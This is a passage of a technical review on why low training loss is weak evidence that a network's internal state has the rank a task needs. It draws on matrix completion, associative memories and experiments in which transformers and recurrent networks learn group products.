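A proof that a task needs a certain rank applies to one target, one input distribution and one scoring method. If any of these changes, a state with too few directions may reach zero training loss, or a loss too close to zero to distinguish from ordinary training error. On this view, a low loss is weak evidence that a state has the rank the structure needs. No single paper argues for the view in full, but research on partly observed matrices and associative memories supports it, as do two of Larson's experiments, one that failed and one that gave a negative result.

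### Directions that the training data do not test

In matrix completion, a network has to reproduce a whole matrix after training on some of its entries. The training loss is the squared error on the observed entries, and the unobserved entries are the test set. Suppose the true matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the training data contain only the diagonal.

If the true matrix is the 2 × 2 identity and only its diagonal is observed, every matrix with rows (1, a) and (b, 1) has zero loss. Such a matrix has determinant 1 − ab, so its rank is 1 whenever ab = 1. Setting a = b = 1 gives the all-ones matrix, which fits the data perfectly but has half the rank of the true matrix and gets both unobserved entries wrong. Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, point out that when the data contain only the diagonal of a d × d matrix,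 for any d, there are zero-loss completions of every rank from 1 to d.

The network affects which of these completions training finds. In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) studied networks that compute the matrix as a product of two or more square factors, with no limit on the rank. With two factors, training on the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix ended at rank 2 for every scale of initial weights they tried. With three or more factors and small initial weights, it tended towards rank 1.

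The difference comes from shared parameters. In a product of two factors, the top-left entry depends on the first row of the left factor and the first column of the right one, while the bottom-right entry depends on the second row and the second column. The two observed entries share no parameters, so fitting one does not affect the other, and nothing aligns the rows. With a third factor in the middle, both observed entries depend on all of that factor's entries, so fitting one affects the other.

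Shin and Yun prove the result for a family of starting points in which each factor has α on the diagonal and α/m everywhere else, with m above 1. For the 2 × 2 case with ones on the diagonal, the two final singular values always add up to 2. With two factors and m = 2, their formula gives 1.8 and 0.2, whatever the value of α. With three factors the singular values satisfy

σ₂^(−1/3) − σ₁^(−1/3) = 2m / (α(m² − 1)).

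For m = 2 and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 13.3, which makes σ₂ about 0.0004. The unobserved entries are 0.9996, so the network has nearly reached the all-ones matrix. As α shrinks, the right-hand side grows without limit and σ₂ goes to zero. However, if the off-diagonal entries start at zero, even a deep network ends at the identity.

Researchers usually count this pull towards low rank as an advantage, and it helped in Shin and Yun's experiments because the hidden matrices had rank 1. If the hidden matrix is instead the identity, the observed entries are the same, but the pull leads to the wrong answer.

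A network can fit its training data with too little rank even when only one observation is missing. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, trained two-factor networks on a 4 × 4 matrix with 15 of its 16 entries observed. The matrix has rank 3 if the missing entry is 1.2 and rank 4 otherwise. Training from large initial weights almost always produced a rank-4 solution. With smaller initial weights, the fourth singular value fell towards zero and the predicted entry approached 1.2. If the true entry were 5, the network would still fit the training data perfectly, but the rank of its solution would be one too low.

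Two factors were enough to produce low rank here because the observed entries were connected, meaning that a path through shared rows and columns links any two of them. When Bai and colleagues tested every observation pattern for a 3 × 3 matrix, the networks found the lowest-rank completion for the connected patterns but not for the disconnected ones. The diagonal is a disconnected pattern, which is why two factors behave differently there.

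Cohen and colleagues suggest a reason for the pull toward low rank. They describe training as movement through a space whose geometry depends on the number of factors, and they calculate that the density of volume in this space grows without bound as a singular value approaches zero. In their simulations, training ended at the low-rank completions with the most volume around them.

A composition task can have the same gap. Suppose every training word in S4 only repeats the same four-cycle. The products then cover just four of the 24 elements, and rotations of a plane by multiples of 90 degrees represent those four faithfully. A two-dimensional state can therefore fit all the training words, although representing all of S4 faithfully takes three dimensions.

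### Scores that tolerate a missing direction

A state with too little rank may also go unnoticed when the data test every direction, because it raises the loss only slightly. When a target has d equal singular values and the network spreads the error evenly, one missing direction adds only about 1/(2d) to the cosine loss.

The table applies this to a threshold of 0.9. A state that keeps k of the d directions can pass if √(k/d) exceeds 0.9, so it can lack just under 19% of them.

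| d | Highest cosine with one direction missing | Added loss | Directions that can be missing at a cosine above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.106 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.913 | 0.087 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.935 | 0.065 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 3 |
| 64 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 12 |

The largest d_min among Larson's five groups is 5, and the 0.9 threshold first fails to detect a single missing direction at d_min = 6. S7, the group of permutations of seven objects, has d_min = 6. A network trained on it could output the correct 6 × 6 matrix with the same direction deleted every time. Each product would score 0.913, so recovery at the 0.9 threshold would be 100%.

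A missing direction still raises the loss, but the increase is only detectable if training is accurate enough. After the longer training run, Larson's uncapped S5 networks reached validation cosines between 0.96 and 0.98 on words of two to five elements. Their loss was still 0.02 to 0.04, even though they had all the rank they needed. A missing direction adds less than 0.04 to the loss once d reaches 13, and about 0.02 at d = 25. From d = 13 upward, then, a network with too little rank could have the same loss as one with slightly imperfect training.

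When the singular values are unequal, the gap can be tiny even if d is small. For a target with singular values 1, 1 and 0.1, leaving out the third direction raises the cosine loss by only 0.0025.

### A constant block in the target

Larson's first attempt at the rank-cap test for groups failed because the identity block in the target never changed. The block raised the target's rank to d_min + 2, but 39 of the 58 training runs had caps of d_min − 1, d_min or d_min + 1. He later replaced the block with zeros.

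The problem is that a network can remove more than 60% of the loss on the group A5 without learning anything about the group. The A5 target is a 5 × 5 matrix with five singular values of 1, three from the icosahedral rotation and two from the identity block. Suppose a network ignores its input and always outputs the identity block with zeros elsewhere. The entry-by-entry products of this output and the target sum to 2, and the two matrices have Frobenius norms of √2 and √5, so the cosine is 2/√10, or 0.632, for every word. The same method gives a cosine of 0.707 for S3 and 0.535 for A6.

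All five singular values are equal, so a capped network gains the same amount of cosine from any direction it fits. The two constant directions are by far the easiest to learn, because the network can produce them without computing the product. Networks with a cap of k learned those first and had only k − 2 directions left for the group. For A5, caps of 2, 3 and 4 left 0, 1 and 2 directions, but the representation needs 3. The highest cap in the sweep was one direction too low, so no capped run could test whether d_min is enough.

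Larson found three signs that this was the cause. First, the cosines of the 39 capped runs differed from the best possible value, √(k/(d_min + 2)), by only 0.028 on average, and the only outliers were two S5 runs at the lowest cap. This rules out poor training as the general explanation. Second, the rank of the part of the state that varied with the input was close to k − 2. Third, when he later put the identity block back at a cap of d_min + 1, the failure returned, while a network with room for both blocks recovered. He registered the sweep as inconclusive.

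The constant block also reduces the penalty for a missing direction. For an A5 state with one direction too few, the minimum cosine loss is 0.184 when the rest of the target is zero, but 0.106 when the rest contains an identity block that the network fits. For A6, the highest possible cosine similarity over the whole matrix rises from 0.894 to 0.926, which is above the usual threshold. A loss averaged over a largely predictable target can therefore be low even when the part that depends on the input is badly wrong.

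### Choosing from a list

In the cases so far, the output has to match a target matrix or vector. Under argmax decoding, the right item only has to score higher than the others on a fixed list, so the output can be much less accurate.

The simplest memory of this kind, which Nichani and colleagues analyse, adds up one matrix for each stored pair:

W = Σ (value)(key)ᵀ.

Suppose the keys and values are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and W stores N pairs. When W multiplies a key, the correct value gets a score of about 1 from its own pair. Every other pair adds interference equal to the product of two random inner products, each about 1/√d in size. These roughly N contributions of about 1/d have random signs, so their sum is about √N/d in size.

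With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the interference has a typical size of 0.1, and the highest of the 10,000 wrong scores is around 0.4, well below 1. The memory picks the right value for all 10,000 keys, ten times as many as exact recall would allow. But the output vector is mostly interference. Its cosine similarity with the correct value is about 1/√(1 + N/d), or 0.30, so practically every key would fail a 0.9 threshold.

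This mechanism still works when the rank is limited. In Nichani and colleagues' low-rank construction, the memory first projects each key onto m random directions. The correct score is then proportional to m and the interference to √(mN/d), so the correct value scores highest as long as N is well below m × d. If W is a product of two factors and one is fixed at random values, a single step of gradient descent on the other produces this construction.

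The capacity of the best possible matrix depends even less on rank. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* proves that, in the limit of large d, a full-rank d × d memory can store N random pairs under argmax decoding if N ln N is below 0.50d². Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated that the factor of 0.50 falls to 0.46 at half the full rank and to 0.31 at a quarter. Halving the rank therefore reduces this capacity by only about 8%, whereas it would halve the capacity under exact recall.

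This is because the singular values of the best matrix range from the largest value down to zero, and capacity is proportional to the sum of the squares of those that the rank limit keeps. The smaller half adds very little to that sum. Giorlandino and colleagues prove that memories of limited rank can reach these thresholds, but their proof that none can exceed them covers only a simplified version of the problem, in which each key has its own separate list of candidates. The networks they trained with cross-entropy matched the shape of the prediction but stored somewhat more pairs than the theory allows. They attribute the excess to the small dimensions.

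However, the rank cannot be arbitrarily low, even with argmax decoding. A rank-1 matrix maps every key to the same line, where the highest score can only go to the candidate at one end or the other. A rank-1 memory can therefore return at most two different values if the scores have no constant term. Larson avoids argmax decoding in his group experiments on the grounds that it would let a rank-1 state recover about d pairs, which overstates what the rule allows. The m × d estimate leaves out logarithmic factors that decide the result at very low rank.

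### Storing an element and acting on it

If the output layer may add a constant to each score, as an ordinary linear layer does, even a single number is enough. Label the 60 elements of A5 from 1 to 60. For each word, let the network write the label s of the product into one entry of its matrix state and leave every other entry at zero. The state has rank 1. Let the output layer give element k the score

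k × s − k²/2.

This equals s²/2 − (s − k)²/2, which is highest for the k closest to s, so the correct element always gets the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by 20 puts the correct element's score 10 above the next highest, which brings the cross-entropy loss below 0.0001. The network has solved the task with one direction, although d_min for A5 is 3.

This is consistent with the theorem about d_min, which concerns states that matrices act on. To update the label when a new element x arrives, the network must send the label of g to the label of gx, using the same map for all 60 elements g. If that map is linear, or linear plus a constant, it either preserves or reverses the order of the labels on the number line. Since it also sends the set of 60 labels to itself, it must be the identity or a reflection about the middle. At least 58 of the 60 elements of A5 therefore need a non-linear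 update, such as a lookup table with 60 × 60 entries.

Sarkar and colleagues' theorem also has a condition on the readout. The labelling meets this condition because the numbers closest to a given label form an interval, which is convex. The only condition not met is that the update be linear.

A network can also avoid updating the state. Larson's encoder writes its matrix once, after reading the whole word, and could have written a label from 1 to 60 instead if the loss had allowed it.

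A lower-rank solution requires more precision. Sixty labels on a line of fixed length lie much closer together than 60 rotations in three dimensions, so noise in the state is more likely to make one label look like another. If the network applies a non-linear update at each step, the update can pull the state back to the nearest label, so errors need not accumulate.

### A task that never needed the rank

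A researcher can also overestimate how much rank a task needs. Larson probably did this in his earlier study of GPT-2 on the ProsQA logic puzzles, which led him to conclude that training ignores rank.

Each puzzle describes a network of made-up categories and asks which of two candidates has a given property. The model, a variant of CODI, reasons without writing out words. For six steps, it feeds its own internal activity back in as the next input. Larson sent that activity through a bottleneck. At each step, a learned map turned GPT-2's 768 numbers into 256, arranged as a 16 × 16 matrix Z, and a second map turned Z back into 768. Some theorists had argued that such a model could follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. If each line took up its own direction in Z, cutting Z down to fewer directions should make the model lose some of them.

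Accuracy stayed flat however far Larson cut the rank. In one configuration, it was 78.4% at both rank 1 and rank 16. Three runs ended with effective ranks of about 4, 12 and 13, and the run with the lowest rank had the second-highest accuracy.

His first explanation was the readout. The map from Z back to GPT-2 was linear, so the gradient that reached Z passed through the same fixed matrix whatever the singular values of Z were, and no term in it favoured any rank. He tested this by training four other readouts:

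- a different parametrisation of the linear map, as a check;
- the same map followed by a non-linear function;
- a readout that also received the singular values of Z directly, through a small network;
- a quadratic readout, built from the products of Z with its own transpose.

All four curves were flat to within about 0.8 percentage points, or one of the 128 puzzles Larson used. The quadratic readout scored 79.7% at every rank, so a flat curve does not require a linear readout, although Larson trained each of these variants only once.

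The negative control, on three ordinary copies of GPT-2 with no matrix, weakened the conclusion more. Their curve was just as flat, varying by 0.2 points on average. Larson then replaced the activity at the same six positions with random noise, and accuracy was 79.6%, 79.2% and 78.2%, compared with 80.0%, 78.8% and 78.0% for the intact models. The ordinary models did not use those positions at all, so a flat curve may mean either that the rank of Z is irrelevant or that the model does not use Z.

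Larson argues that the spread of effective ranks across seeds decides between the two, because irrelevant positions would not produce it. This is not convincing, because if the answer hardly depends on Z, the loss does not constrain the rank of Z either, and different seeds could easily end at 4, 12 and 13. Other results in the study also suggest that the answer hardly depends on Z. A simple classifier given Z predicted the answer less accurately than one given the activity of a GPT-2 never trained on the puzzles (0.673 against 0.846, where 0.5 is chance). When the classifier given Z only had to tell the right candidate from the wrong one, it scored between 0.50 and 0.56. Models with Z were also no more accurate than models without it. Replacing Z with noise would have tested this directly, but Larson reports the noise test only for the models without Z.

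Even if the models did use Z, a single direction is enough to represent the choice between one right answer and one wrong one. Larson's models therefore had more rank than they needed, and the study contains no rank-deficient solution in the strict sense. It does show that a task's apparent complexity is a poor guide to the rank it needs, and that a test of rank needs a control in which the state demonstrably matters.

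### What the rank bound still covers

Defenders of the opposing view can reply that none of these cases contradicts a theorem, because each drops an assumption that the rank bound needs. Yoon's excess-risk theorem requires inputs that vary along every direction, and unobserved matrix entries break the corresponding condition for matrix completion. The bound for stored pairs requires exact recall, which argmax decoding does not. The bound for groups requires matrices that act on the state, which the labelled A5 network lacks. No minimum rank above 1 is known for ProsQA.

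The bound on the loss still applied to the tolerant score and the constant block. It keeps the loss above zero by an amount that can be calculated in advance, and most of the capped networks in Larson's failed sweep ended close to that value. The shortfall was present in the loss, but the threshold and the padding hid it from the experimenter.

The reply is correct, and the penalty for too little rank can be large where the assumptions hold. In Yoon's synthetic task, noise alone produced an error of 0.48, and using rank 2 instead of 3 added 8.8, about 18 times as much. Larson's later experiments show that an experimenter can satisfy the assumptions on purpose.

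But the reply also limits what the opposing view can claim. A language model trains with cross-entropy over a fixed vocabulary, through a learned output layer, and nobody has checked whether its training text tests every direction its internal states might need. In such a network, low loss cannot show that the state has the rank that some algebraic structure requires.

The missing rank also matters more in some cases than in others. The all-ones matrix is wrong on every entry outside the training data. The labelled A5 network has an equally negligible training loss but gives the right product for every word, even though it uses two fewer directions than d_min.

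## The view that what matters is which states a network tells apart

Zhang and Li ask which group elements a trained network treats as the same, rather than how many directions it uses, and they describe the answer in terms of cosets. The number of directions is an unreliable guide to what a network has learned. A network that labels the elements of A5 from 1 to 60 separates all of them with a single direction, while a network that uses three directions, as many as A5 needs for a faithful representation, can still fail to separate some elements.

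### Combining summaries and updating them

Suppose a network keeps a summary of the product so far, which may contain less information than the product itself. Two elements are in the same class if they have the same summary. The possible classes depend on how the network computes new summaries from old ones.

One way is to summarise separate stretches of the input and then combine the summaries. The summary of gh then depends only on the summaries of g and h, so replacing a factor with another that has the same summary doesn't change the summary of the product. Let N be the set of elements that have the same summary as the identity e. If n is in N, then gng⁻¹ has the same summary as geg⁻¹, which is e, so gng⁻¹ is also in N. Similar replacements show that N contains the products and inverses of its elements, so N is a normal subgroup. Two elements g and h have the same summary exactly when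 gh⁻¹ is in N, so the classes of elements with the same summary are the cosets of N, and the summary is a quotient.

The other way is to update the summary after each input, so that the summary of gx depends only on the summary of g and the input x. If g and g′ have the same summary, then so do gx and g′x, but xg and xg′ may have different summaries. Let H again be the set of elements with the same summary as e. If a and b are in H, then ab has the same summary as eb = b, so ab is in H. Multiplying a and e on the right by a⁻¹ shows that a⁻¹ is in H too, so H is a subgroup. Multiplying g and q on the right by q⁻¹ shows that they have the same summary exactly when gq⁻¹ is in H, that is, when g is in the right coset Hq. H does not have to be normal, because inputs multiply only on the right.

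A network can follow one object among five by storing its current place and updating it after every rearrangement. This approach can fail if the network summarises the two halves of a sequence separately. Suppose the first half moves object 1 to place 3, but the summary of the second half records only where an object in place 1 would go. The network then can't work out the final place of object 1 from the summaries, because they don't include where the second half moves an object in place 3.

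Both results concern exact summaries. They set limits on what each kind of network could track, but finding the classes a trained network uses requires experiments.

### Transformers that stop at a quotient

Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers with about 3.2 million parameters to predict the running product at each of 100 positions. In the main experiments the inputs were random elements of the whole group.

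The clearest example is A4, which has 12 elements. Its normal subgroup V4 divides it into three classes of four. Multiplying these classes works like adding numbers modulo 3, so a network can find the class of a product by assigning 0, 1 or 2 to each input and adding the values modulo 3.

One of the trained networks did no better than this at later positions. Over positions 17 to 100, it predicted the right class 99.96% of the time but the right element only 24.98% of the time. It placed 0.05% of its probability outside the right class and spread the rest almost evenly over the class's four members. On the cyclic group of order 8, however, the same design predicted 99.26% of the elements correctly.

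If a network identifies a class of f elements but cannot tell its members apart, its accuracy should be 1/f when it picks the right class. This prediction has no adjustable parameters and fits the results closely. The table gives the range over two or three runs per group. SL(2,3) is a group of 24 matrices whose entries are integers modulo 3. The losses are calculated for a network that always finds the right class and spreads its probability evenly over the members.

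| Group | Order | Class size f | 1/f | Accuracy when the class is right | Loss | Loss at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% | 2.08 | 3.18 |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% | 2.48 | 3.18 |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% | 4.09 | 4.79 |
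| A5 | 60 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.68% | 4.09 | 4.09 |

A4 and SL(2,3) both have three classes, but the classes of SL(2,3) are twice as large and accuracy on it is half as high. A5 has no normal subgroups except itself and {e}, so there is no partial quotient to learn, and the networks stayed at chance accuracy.

A linear classifier also failed to find the missing information in the activity of the last layer. In A4, SL(2,3) and S4, it identified the class more than 99.9% of the time but did no better than chance on the member within the class. The information may still have been present, because in a separate test on D4, a linear classifier could not read a feature that was the product of two features it could read.

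The networks for SL(2,3) come close to a rank-deficient solution in the sense used here. In the last layer, the average states of the three classes were 114 to 124 degrees apart, which is close to even spacing around a circle, and the spread within a class was 0.24% of the distance between classes. The three averages lie in a plane, but a faithful representation of SL(2,3) needs four dimensions because the group contains a copy of Q8, which itself needs four.

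In *Ceiling of a Task*, a separate team, He, Fan and colleagues (2026), found the same behaviour in four-layer transformers trained on a different group, A4 × Z5. Each of its 60 elements consists of an element of A4 and a number modulo 5, and its largest commutative quotient again has classes of four elements. In six runs, the networks identified the class with an accuracy of at least 0.999, but the element with an accuracy between 0.249 and 0.251. A4 × Z5 is solvable, and circuits of a fixed depth can compute the whole product for solvable groups, so no known limit on shallow computation explains why these networks stopped at the quotient.

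Some networks do not learn even a quotient. On S5, the only useful quotient is the sign. When He and colleagues supplied the correct running product at every position, for sequences of 16 to 128 elements, 21 of 27 networks learned the sign, five did not and one was in between. When they gave only the final answer as a target, for sequences of 16 to 64 elements, the networks did not learn the sign. Zhang and Li also trained on every running product, so the evidence for quotient solutions comes from unusually detailed supervision.

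### What the inputs determine without their order

The classes in the table come from the abelianisation, the largest quotient in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Its kernel is the commutator subgroup, generated by all products of the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹. For A4 this subgroup is V4, and for S4 it is A4.

Zhang and Li prove that a network ignoring the order of its inputs can recover exactly the abelianisation. One direction is immediate, because the images of the inputs in the abelianisation commute, so the number of times each input occurs determines the class of the product.

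For the other direction, suppose a network ignores order and always gives the right value of some property of the product. Take a sequence that starts with x, y and z and continues with identity elements. Swapping y and z leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the product from xyz to xzy, and these differ by a commutator:

xyz = (xzy)(y⁻¹z⁻¹yz).

Since x can be any element, xzy can be any element of the group. For any element g, the property therefore has the same value at g and at g times any commutator, so it cannot distinguish two elements in the same class. The argument requires at least three inputs because with two there is no free element x, and a network that ignores order can recover somewhat more.

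This theorem concerns properties that a network gets right on every sequence. A network could still guess the element better than 1/f on average, because some collections of inputs make certain products more likely. The extreme case is a sequence of identity elements, whose product is certain. Zhang and Li prove that for random inputs from a finite group, this advantage shrinks as the sequence gets longer. After t inputs, the best possible accuracy exceeds 1/f by at most

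(1 − 1/f) × √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1)).

For A4 the bound is 0.66 percentage points at t = 17. Direct calculation shows that the true advantage is much smaller. The best network that ignores order would identify 50% of the products of three elements, 27% of the products of eight and about 25.02% of the products of 17. From position 17 onwards, a network that ignores order can therefore barely exceed 25% accuracy.

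Zhang and Li tested whether the transformers ignored order by shuffling the inputs before each position and comparing the output probabilities with the original ones. The average difference in 28 runs was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1, at positions beyond those that a network tracked exactly. This near-insensitivity to order explains the results on S4 better than the theorem about combining summaries, which would allow a transformer to track the quotient S3, with its six classes of four elements. The networks in the main experiments tracked only parity.

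Some transformers went further under other training conditions. Zhang and Li trained three-layer transformers on S4 with only odd permutations as inputs, and one network tracked the S3 quotient. It nearly always identified the class correctly up to position 20, but its accuracy fell to 72% by position 100. When it got the class right, it chose the right element 25% of the time. This quotient is not commutative, so the network must have used the order of its inputs. Five of 21 such runs, on seven groups, stopped at an intermediate quotient.

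### How a quotient solution shows in the loss

On A4, the quotient solution has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, at each position, compared with ln 12, or 2.48, for uniform guessing. A network that tracks the full product can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The probabilities Zhang and Li measured also imply a loss of about 1.39. The quotient solution removes 1.10 of the 2.48, and the remaining loss makes it easy to recognise.

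This supports the view that missing structure raises the loss. A transformer that tracks only a quotient of the group has a high loss, so it is not an example of a rank-deficient solution with low loss. The part it learns can be quite small. On S5, learning the sign of the permutation lowers the loss from 4.79 to 4.09, or about 15%.

The loss is this informative only at later positions, because the transformers track the first few products exactly. A network for S4 that got the first nine products right and then tracked only parity would have an average loss of 0.91 × 2.48, or 2.26, over 100 positions, but zero loss on sequences of nine elements or fewer. (Zhang and Li had one run that, after five million updates, was at least 75% accurate on each of the first nine positions and no further.) Larson's words have at most eight elements, so a test at that length could miss a quotient solution.

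Deeper networks need to be tested on longer sequences. He and colleagues measured how far transformers could follow the running product in A5 with at least 90% accuracy at every position. Transformers with two layers reached about 8 positions, those with four reached about 30, and those with eight reached about 110. A5 has no smaller nontrivial quotient that a network could track beyond that point. A network with eight layers could therefore have a low loss over its first 100 positions and do no better than chance at position 200.

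### Twenty cosets at the corners of a dodecahedron

In principle, recurrent networks can track cosets of subgroups that are not normal. A5 is a good test because all its partial classes are such cosets. Zhang and Li trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on A5. Both are standard recurrent designs whose gates control how much of the old state to keep.

All six networks went through a stage in which they tracked the cosets of a three-element subgroup. The subgroup consists of the identity and the two rotations of three objects that leave the other two in place. Each of its 20 cosets specifies where two of the five objects are, but not how the other three are arranged. During this stage the networks chose the right element about a third of the time. If they gave the three elements of each coset equal probability, their loss was ln 3, or about 1.10.

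An accuracy of one third could have other causes, so Zhang and Li looked at the errors. If the true product is q and a network wrongly predicts another element p of the same right coset Hq, then pq⁻¹ is in H. Averaged over the stages, pq⁻¹ was in H for 97% of the errors. The reverse order, q⁻¹p, gives a cycle of three objects, and which cycle it is depends on q. A5 has 20 such cycles, two of them in H, so q⁻¹p should be in H about 10% of the time, and the measured rate was 9.8%.

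The stage was temporary. Five of the six networks ended above 99% accuracy, and the sixth reached about 99% before its accuracy dropped. The result depends on training settings, since GRUs trained at a higher learning rate never got above 4% accuracy and showed no coset stage. Zhang and Li chose the lower rate after seeing that failure.

They then looked for the coset in the recurrent state. For each of the 20 cosets, they averaged the states of one layer over many sequences and found the directions along which the averages differed. In four of the networks, three directions were enough, and the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron in those three dimensions.

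Each input moved the averages as the geometry suggests. For every element of A5, Zhang and Li fitted a single orthogonal map to carry each average to the average of the next coset. Across the six networks, the mean squared error was at most 0.23% of the squared length of the averages. When they paired the averages at random, the error was at least 65%. Individual states follow this pattern less closely, as they vary around their average and move back towards it after each input.

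To test whether the networks used these directions, Zhang and Li took pairs of sequences that were in different cosets at position 50 and replaced the few relevant components of one sequence's state with those of the other. The network then processed the remaining 50 inputs of the sequence whose state they had changed. If the components carry the coset, later predictions should follow the donor sequence's coset, updated by those inputs. Between 90.0% and 99.9% of predictions did, nearly as many as when they replaced the whole layer's state. When they replaced everything except these components, 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions still followed the original coset.

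The other two networks, both LSTMs, used seven directions for the same 20 cosets. The cosets formed a dodecahedron along three of these directions, and the other four mainly recorded the place of one object. Exchanging either set of directions alone transferred the coset only 16% to 21% of the time, but exchanging both did so more than 99% of the time.

### Why three dimensions do not prove a faithful state

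The minimal faithful dimension of A5, d_min, is 3. Four of the recurrent networks used exactly three directions to carry the group state, but they failed to distinguish elements of A5 within groups of three. Using d_min directions therefore does not show that a network distinguishes all the elements. The two LSTMs that used seven directions, more than twice the minimum, failed to distinguish just as many.

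The explanation lies in the difference between a matrix and a vector. Suppose the state starts as a row vector w, and each input x multiplies it by a matrix R_x. After a sequence with product q, the state is wR_q. There are two ways to lose information here:

- Two products q and q′ have the same matrix if q′q⁻¹ is in the kernel of the representation. The kernel is always normal, so for A5 it can only be {e} or the whole group. Unless every input leaves the state unchanged, the matrices are faithful.
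- The same two products lead to the same state if q′q⁻¹ leaves the vector w unchanged. The elements that do this form the stabiliser of w, which is a subgroup but does not have to be normal.

A rotation can leave a state unchanged even when its matrix is not the identity. For example, a 120-degree turn of a dodecahedron about the axis through one corner moves 18 of the other 19 corners but leaves that corner in place. If w points to that corner, the state is the same before and after the turn.

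The same 60 rotations produce states of very different quality depending on the direction of w. The table lists the possible cases for a non-zero w in three dimensions, with the best accuracy and loss achievable on random inputs in each case.

| Direction of w | Different states | Elements per state | Best accuracy | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre of a face of the dodecahedron | 12 | 5 | 20% | 1.61 |
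| corner | 20 | 3 | 33% | 1.10 |
| midpoint of an edge | 30 | 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| anywhere else | 60 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The states in each row are spread equally over the three dimensions, so their effective rank is 3 in all four cases, even though the loss differs from case to case.

Zhang and Li also explain why the networks with three directions learned a dodecahedron. A5 has no non-trivial linear action in fewer than three dimensions. In three dimensions, a three-element subgroup fixes only the points on one axis, so w must lie on that axis, and applying A5's rotations to w gives the corners of a regular dodecahedron. This shows that the code is the smallest possible for these cosets, but not why training selects those cosets.

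None of this contradicts the theorem of Sarkar and colleagues, which applies only to networks that give the right product for every sequence. The recurrent networks did not do this during the coset stage. Larson's experiments also avoid the problem, because his target is the whole matrix rather than one vector that the matrix moves. A matrix determines what happens to every vector, and only an element of the kernel leaves all of them unchanged.

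The difference between transformers and recurrent networks is less certain than the algebra. Zhang and Li compared the errors of five transformers trained on S5 with all 156 subgroups of S5 at 7,430 points during training, and never found one tracking the cosets of a non-normal subgroup. Recurrent networks trained on S5 often tracked such cosets, and one LSTM tracked classes of 24, then 6, then 2 elements before it tracked S5 exactly. But with one of three random seeds, a transformer that also fed the output of its last layer into the next position temporarily tracked the cosets of a non-normal subgroup of S4. Zhang and Li treat the contrast as an observation and not as a limit on what transformers can do.

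### The dispute over networks that multiply two elements

Researchers had already disagreed about cosets and representations in a simpler setting, where a network receives two elements x and y and must output their product. These networks have no running state, only a single hidden layer followed by an output layer that scores every candidate z.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that such networks multiply matrices. They found that each neuron's weights were combinations of the matrix entries of one irreducible representation ρ. On their account, the network turns x and y into ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is highest when xyz⁻¹ is the identity, which means z = xy.

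*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2024) describes a process of elimination in the same networks. Each neuron is associated with a set of group elements built from cosets. Its two inputs cancel exactly when the product xy is in that set. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of elements outside the set relative to those inside, which rules out some wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues argued that both descriptions were accurate but incomplete. The first did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices when they can only add their inputs and set negative totals to zero. The second allowed many choices of weights, including some that would perform badly.

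Their own explanation starts from a finite set of vectors that the representation permutes. For S5 in four dimensions, these are five evenly spaced vectors. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair (b, b′) of these vectors, and all of them use one further vector a. Up to scaling, a neuron adds the following to the score of z, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

−(bᵀρ(z)b′) × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′).

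Since ρ permutes the five vectors, we can rename them as c = ρ(x)⁻¹b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. With g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the same term becomes

−(cᵀρ(g)c′) × ReLU(aᵀ(c − c′)).

The total over all pairs depends only on g, which is the identity exactly when z is the right answer.

For S5, the right answer gets the highest score. If the five vectors have length 1, then cᵀρ(g)c′ is 1 when g moves c′ to c and −1/4 otherwise. The identity moves c′ to c only if the two are equal, and the ReLU factor is then zero, so the penalty never applies. Any other g moves at least one vector to a different one. The ReLU factor is positive for at least one of these moves, provided a has a different inner product with each of the five vectors. Every wrong answer therefore receives a penalty.

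Both earlier findings follow from these weights. The term bᵀρ(x)a is a combination of matrix entries of ρ, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also stays the same when x changes to hx, for any h that fixes b, so it is constant on the right cosets of the stabiliser of b. This explains the cosets that Stander and colleagues found. In S5 that stabiliser has 24 elements, so this part of the neuron distinguishes only five classes. The neurons together can still separate all 120 elements, because only the identity fixes all five vectors. The recurrent networks on A5 did not separate all the elements of their group because they tracked only one vector, which has a non-trivial stabiliser.

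Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by writing a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. For 45% of their networks the guarantee was at least 95%, and the calculation took 30% of the time needed to check every pair of inputs. They obtained no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. Their explanation therefore has strong support in the networks with guarantees of at least 95% and weaker support in the rest.

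## Whether training leaves a low-rank solution once it is in one

Zhang and Li trained six recurrent networks on A5. All six first learned classes of three elements and later came close to tracking every element. Most of their transformers for S4 got no further than parity. An incomplete state can therefore be temporary in some networks and lasting in others. It can also look lasting only because training ended too soon.

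### A missing direction in a linear network

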